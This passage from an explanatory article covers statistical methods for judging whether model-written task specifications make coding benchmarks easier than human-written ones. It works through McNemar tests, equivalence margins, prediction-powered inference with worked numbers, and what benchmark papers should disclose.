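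The raters agreed 60% of the time, and the reported kappa of 0.31 implies that about 42% agreement was expected by chance, since (0.60 − 0.42)/(1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.31. Their agreement was better than chance, but low enough that different raters could produce considerably different results. A software project manager and someone in an accounts office may also have different ideas of a natural request, so raters should know the kind of user the benchmark is meant to represent.

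A small study can easily miss a real difference. In *PersonaForge* (2026), annotators tried to tell real users from simulated ones in 64 transcripts and were right 51.6% of the time. The margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, so the true figure could be over 60%. The annotators also agreed with each other no more than chance would predict. This could mean that the transcripts contained no visible clues, or that the annotators weren't good at spotting them. Including some obviously artificial texts would help distinguish these explanations, because competent annotators should catch them.

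### Why natural text can still be easier

*UNSPECIFIC* also shows why passing a naturalness check doesn't establish equal difficulty. Sharma and colleagues made some of the constraints harder and had GPT-5 Mini write articles from each version. A judge model then checked how many constraints the articles satisfied.

| How the model wrote the constraints | Human version more natural | Tie | Model version more natural | Constraints satisfied |
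|---|---|---|---|---|
| From one article | 59% | 5% | 36% | 89.7% |
| From two articles | 40% | 14% | 46% | 95.1% |
| From two articles, then made all of them harder | 48% | 3% | 49% | 71.8% |
| From two articles, then made only the trivial ones harder | 41% | 11% | 48% | 78.2% |

The second and fourth versions did about equally well on naturalness, but GPT-5 Mini satisfied 95.1% of the constraints in one and 78.2% in the other. The naturalness figures come from only 25 instructions per version, so they don't prove the two were equally natural. But a benchmark builder who relied on these ratings would have had no warning of the 17-point difference in difficulty.

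Zerhoudi found a similar problem with classifiers. He ranked ten search systems using clicks from four programs that simulated people searching. On one set of real search data, a classifier could distinguish two of the simulators from real users about equally well, with AUCs of 0.910 and 0.919. The first simulator's ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.82 with a ranking based on trusted relevance labels. The second's had a tau of only 0.07, because it chose results by their position on the page and ignored their content.

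Across 48 combinations of simulator, dataset and random seed, the correlation between the classifier's AUC and ranking agreement was 0.09. They covered only four simulators and two datasets, so the exact figure may not apply elsewhere. Some other measures of resemblance predicted ranking agreement better, particularly how closely the simulator matched real users in how far down the page they clicked.

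A solver's success can depend on a few words that barely affect how natural a request sounds. Someone in the accounts office could plausibly write either "can you fix it" or "can you fix it so it skips those", but only the second tells the solver to leave undated expenses out of the totals. In RealSWE, this kind of information mattered much more than style, but a reader asked about naturalness would probably pay more attention to style.

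### Running the same tasks with both texts

A paired comparison avoids having to guess which features matter. A good procedure would be:

1. Choose a random sample of tasks from the benchmark.
2. Ask people who resemble the intended users to write a specification for each task without seeing the solution.
3. Have models from several families write their own versions.
4. Run solvers from those families, and at least one unrelated solver, on every version, with the same tools and time limits.
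5. Record whether each solver passes each task, and repeat the runs if possible.

Using existing GitHub issues takes less work than writing new specifications, but a solver that has memorized a public issue and its fix may score higher on the human-written version, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

Suppose one solver attempts 100 tasks with both texts:

| | Passes with human-written text | Fails with human-written text |
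|---|---|---|
| **Passes with model-written text** | 52 | 16 |
| **Fails with model-written text** | 6 | 26 |

The solver scores 68% with the model-written text and 58% with the human-written text, so the score gap is 10 percentage points.

The exact McNemar test estimates how easily chance could produce such a result. As *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) explains, it uses only the tasks where the two results differ, of which there are 22 here. If the text made no difference, each of these tasks would be equally likely to favour either version, like a coin toss. The probability of at least 16 heads in 22 tosses is 110,056/2²², or about 2.6%. Doubling this to allow for a gap in either direction gives

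p = 2 × 110,056 / 4,194,304 ≈ 0.052

This is borderline evidence of a gap. The size of the gap is also very uncertain, with a standard error of

√(16 + 6 − (16 − 6)²/100) / 100 = √21 / 100 ≈ 0.046

or 4.6 points. An approximate 95% interval runs from 1 to 19 points. If the builder had used a different set of 100 tasks for each text, the standard error would have been about 6.8 points, because differences in task difficulty would have added noise.

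#### When a test finds no gap

A high p-value doesn't show that two texts are equally difficult. In Arman and Molybog's comparison of 58 tasks, the solver passed five of them only without the short description and one only with it. The exact test gives p = 2 × 7/64, or about 0.22, but six differing results are too few to rule out a meaningful effect.

A builder who wants to claim that the texts are equivalent should decide in advance how large a gap would be acceptable, then check that the whole confidence interval falls within that limit. If the limit is 3 points in either direction and results differ on 22% of tasks, as in the example above, the builder would need more than 900 tasks even if the measured gap were zero.

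A solver can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, even when the text is the same. Running the human-written version twice shows how often this happens. If about 20 of 100 results change between identical runs, then 22 changes between the human-written and model-written versions don't suggest that the wording affected many tasks. Averaging several runs per version reduces this noise.

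#### Several writers and solvers

A benchmark builder needs several writer models and several solvers to detect whether solvers do better on specifications written by a model from their own family. Some writer models also preserve the solvers' rankings better than others, as Majurski and Matuszek found with test questions.

Testing more combinations also creates more chances for false alarms. Three writers and five solvers give 15 score gaps. If the tests were independent and none of the gaps were real, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 could be slightly over half. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* adjusts for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results reported as significant.

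A sample that can detect a large score gap may be too small to check a ranking. Suppose two solvers' gaps each have a standard error of 4.6 points. If the errors are independent, the difference between the gaps has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so the difference would have to be about 13 points to stand out clearly from chance. A much smaller difference is enough to swap the ranks of two solvers with similar scores.

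Simulated users can be compared with real people even when the task is a conversation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators in the role of the customer on 165 tasks from τ-bench. The simulated customers were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with real people.

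Even a large and precise comparison applies only to the kinds of human writers it includes.

### Correcting the score on a larger set

A builder may have human-written specifications for only a small part of a benchmark. Prediction-powered inference uses that part to correct the score on the rest. As *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) explains, the method uses a small set of real results to estimate and correct the bias in a much larger synthetic set. For a benchmark:

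corrected score = score on the large model-written set + average of (human-text result − model-text result) on the paired tasks

Suppose the solver from the earlier example passes 70% of another 1,000 tasks with model-written specifications. On the 100 paired tasks, it scored 10 points lower with the human-written text, so its corrected score is 70% − 10%, or 60%. The standard error combines the uncertainty in both parts:

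√(0.21/100 + 0.70 × 0.30/1,000) ≈ 0.048

The 100 human-written specifications alone would give a score of 58%, with a standard error of √(0.58 × 0.42/100), or about 4.9 points. The correction reduces this only to 4.8 points, so the 1,000 extra tasks reduce the error about as much as five more human-written specifications would. Even an unlimited number of extra tasks would reduce it only to 4.6 points, because the builder would still have only 100 pairs from which to estimate the gap.

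#### When the correction helps more

The correction helps more when the same tasks tend to pass or fail with both the human-written and model-written texts. If the two scores are similar, the correlation between paired results has to exceed about 0.5 for the simple formula to give a better estimate than the human-written tasks alone, even with a very large synthetic set. In the example, the correlation is 0.55.

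Suppose the solver instead passed 56 tasks with both texts, 12 only with the model-written text and 2 only with the human-written text. The scores would still be 68% and 58%, but the correlation would be 0.72. The corrected score would have a standard error of 3.9 points, the same improvement as adding about 60 human-written specifications.

A builder can also give the model-written results less weight. A refinement called PPI++, which *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes, chooses the weight that makes the estimate most precise. With a weight of w, the corrected score in the original example is

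58% + w × (70% − 68%)

A weight of 1 gives the earlier answer of 60%, and a weight of 0 ignores the larger set. The best weight here is about 0.52, which gives 59% with a standard error of 4.2 points. This lowers the standard error about as much as adding 37 human-written specifications would, so weighting makes the correction much more useful.

However, the builder has to estimate the weight from the same small sample, which can make the result look slightly more precise than it is. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) found that with small samples, intervals from all the methods it tested contained the true value less often than they should have.

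Correlation also matters in robotics. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) ran 60 robot trials both in reality and in simulation, then added hundreds more in simulation alone. Their method reduced the number of real trials needed for the same precision by over 25% when the correlation between paired results averaged 0.72, by over 20% at 0.59, and not at all at −0.05.

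The researchers made their simulated results more predictive by averaging many runs with slightly different starting positions. A benchmark builder could similarly average several attempts at each model-written specification.

The review *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026) describes a comparison based on two human surveys. When the correction gave full weight to the model's answers, it was less precise than using the human answers alone. With a tuned weight, it improved precision in one case by as much as adding about 14% more human respondents would.

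#### What the correction assumes

The paired tasks have to represent the larger set. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) states the usual assumptions that the items are independent and that the ones with human labels are a random sample.

The second assumption can easily fail in coding benchmarks, because planted bugs and undiscussed code changes have no human-written issues. A gap measured on reported bugs may not apply to planted ones, and sampling more reported bugs wouldn't fix this. One solution is to choose tasks at random from the whole benchmark, then have people use the broken programs and report what went wrong. This works even for planted bugs that nobody has reported.

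The builder also has to calculate a separate correction for each solver, since the model-written text may have given some of them an advantage. Categories such as bug fixes and feature requests need separate corrections too. As Hou and Wang point out about survey data, correcting an average doesn't make the individual synthetic records more accurate.

### What a benchmark paper should disclose

Readers need to know how a benchmark's specifications were made before they can judge what its scores mean. The most useful details are:

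- **The author of each specification.** This includes the writer model's exact version, the full prompt and settings, and any human editing. DSCodeBench's "human-written" problem descriptions show why a simple label isn't enough.
- **What the author could see.** The paper should state whether the writer had the fix, the hidden tests or only the broken program.
- **What the builder removed.** The paper should give the number of tasks that each filter rejected and name any model that helped to choose them. Zerhoudi's toolkit discarded 14,311 single-query records from one set of search data, and he notes that papers using the data rarely report this figure.
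- **The intended users.** A score for detailed maintainer reports shouldn't become a general claim about requests from the public.
- **The results of any checks.** For ratings, this means the number of raters and their level of agreement. For classifiers, it means the results of the controls as well as the accuracy.
- **The paired results for each solver.** All four counts are necessary, because totals alone don't allow readers to run a McNemar test. Task-by-task results are better still, since they also allow comparisons between solvers.
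- **Missing results.** Arman and Molybog compared only tasks where the solver produced a usable edit under every condition, and it failed to do so slightly more often when it had extra documentation. Leaving out such failures can bias a comparison.

Publishing the specifications would let others repeat these checks, but it would also make it easier to train future models on them. A builder who wants to keep the tasks private could publish a random sample and retire those tasks. If a benchmark has no human-written specifications for comparison, its paper should describe the scores as results on text from a particular writer model and prompt.
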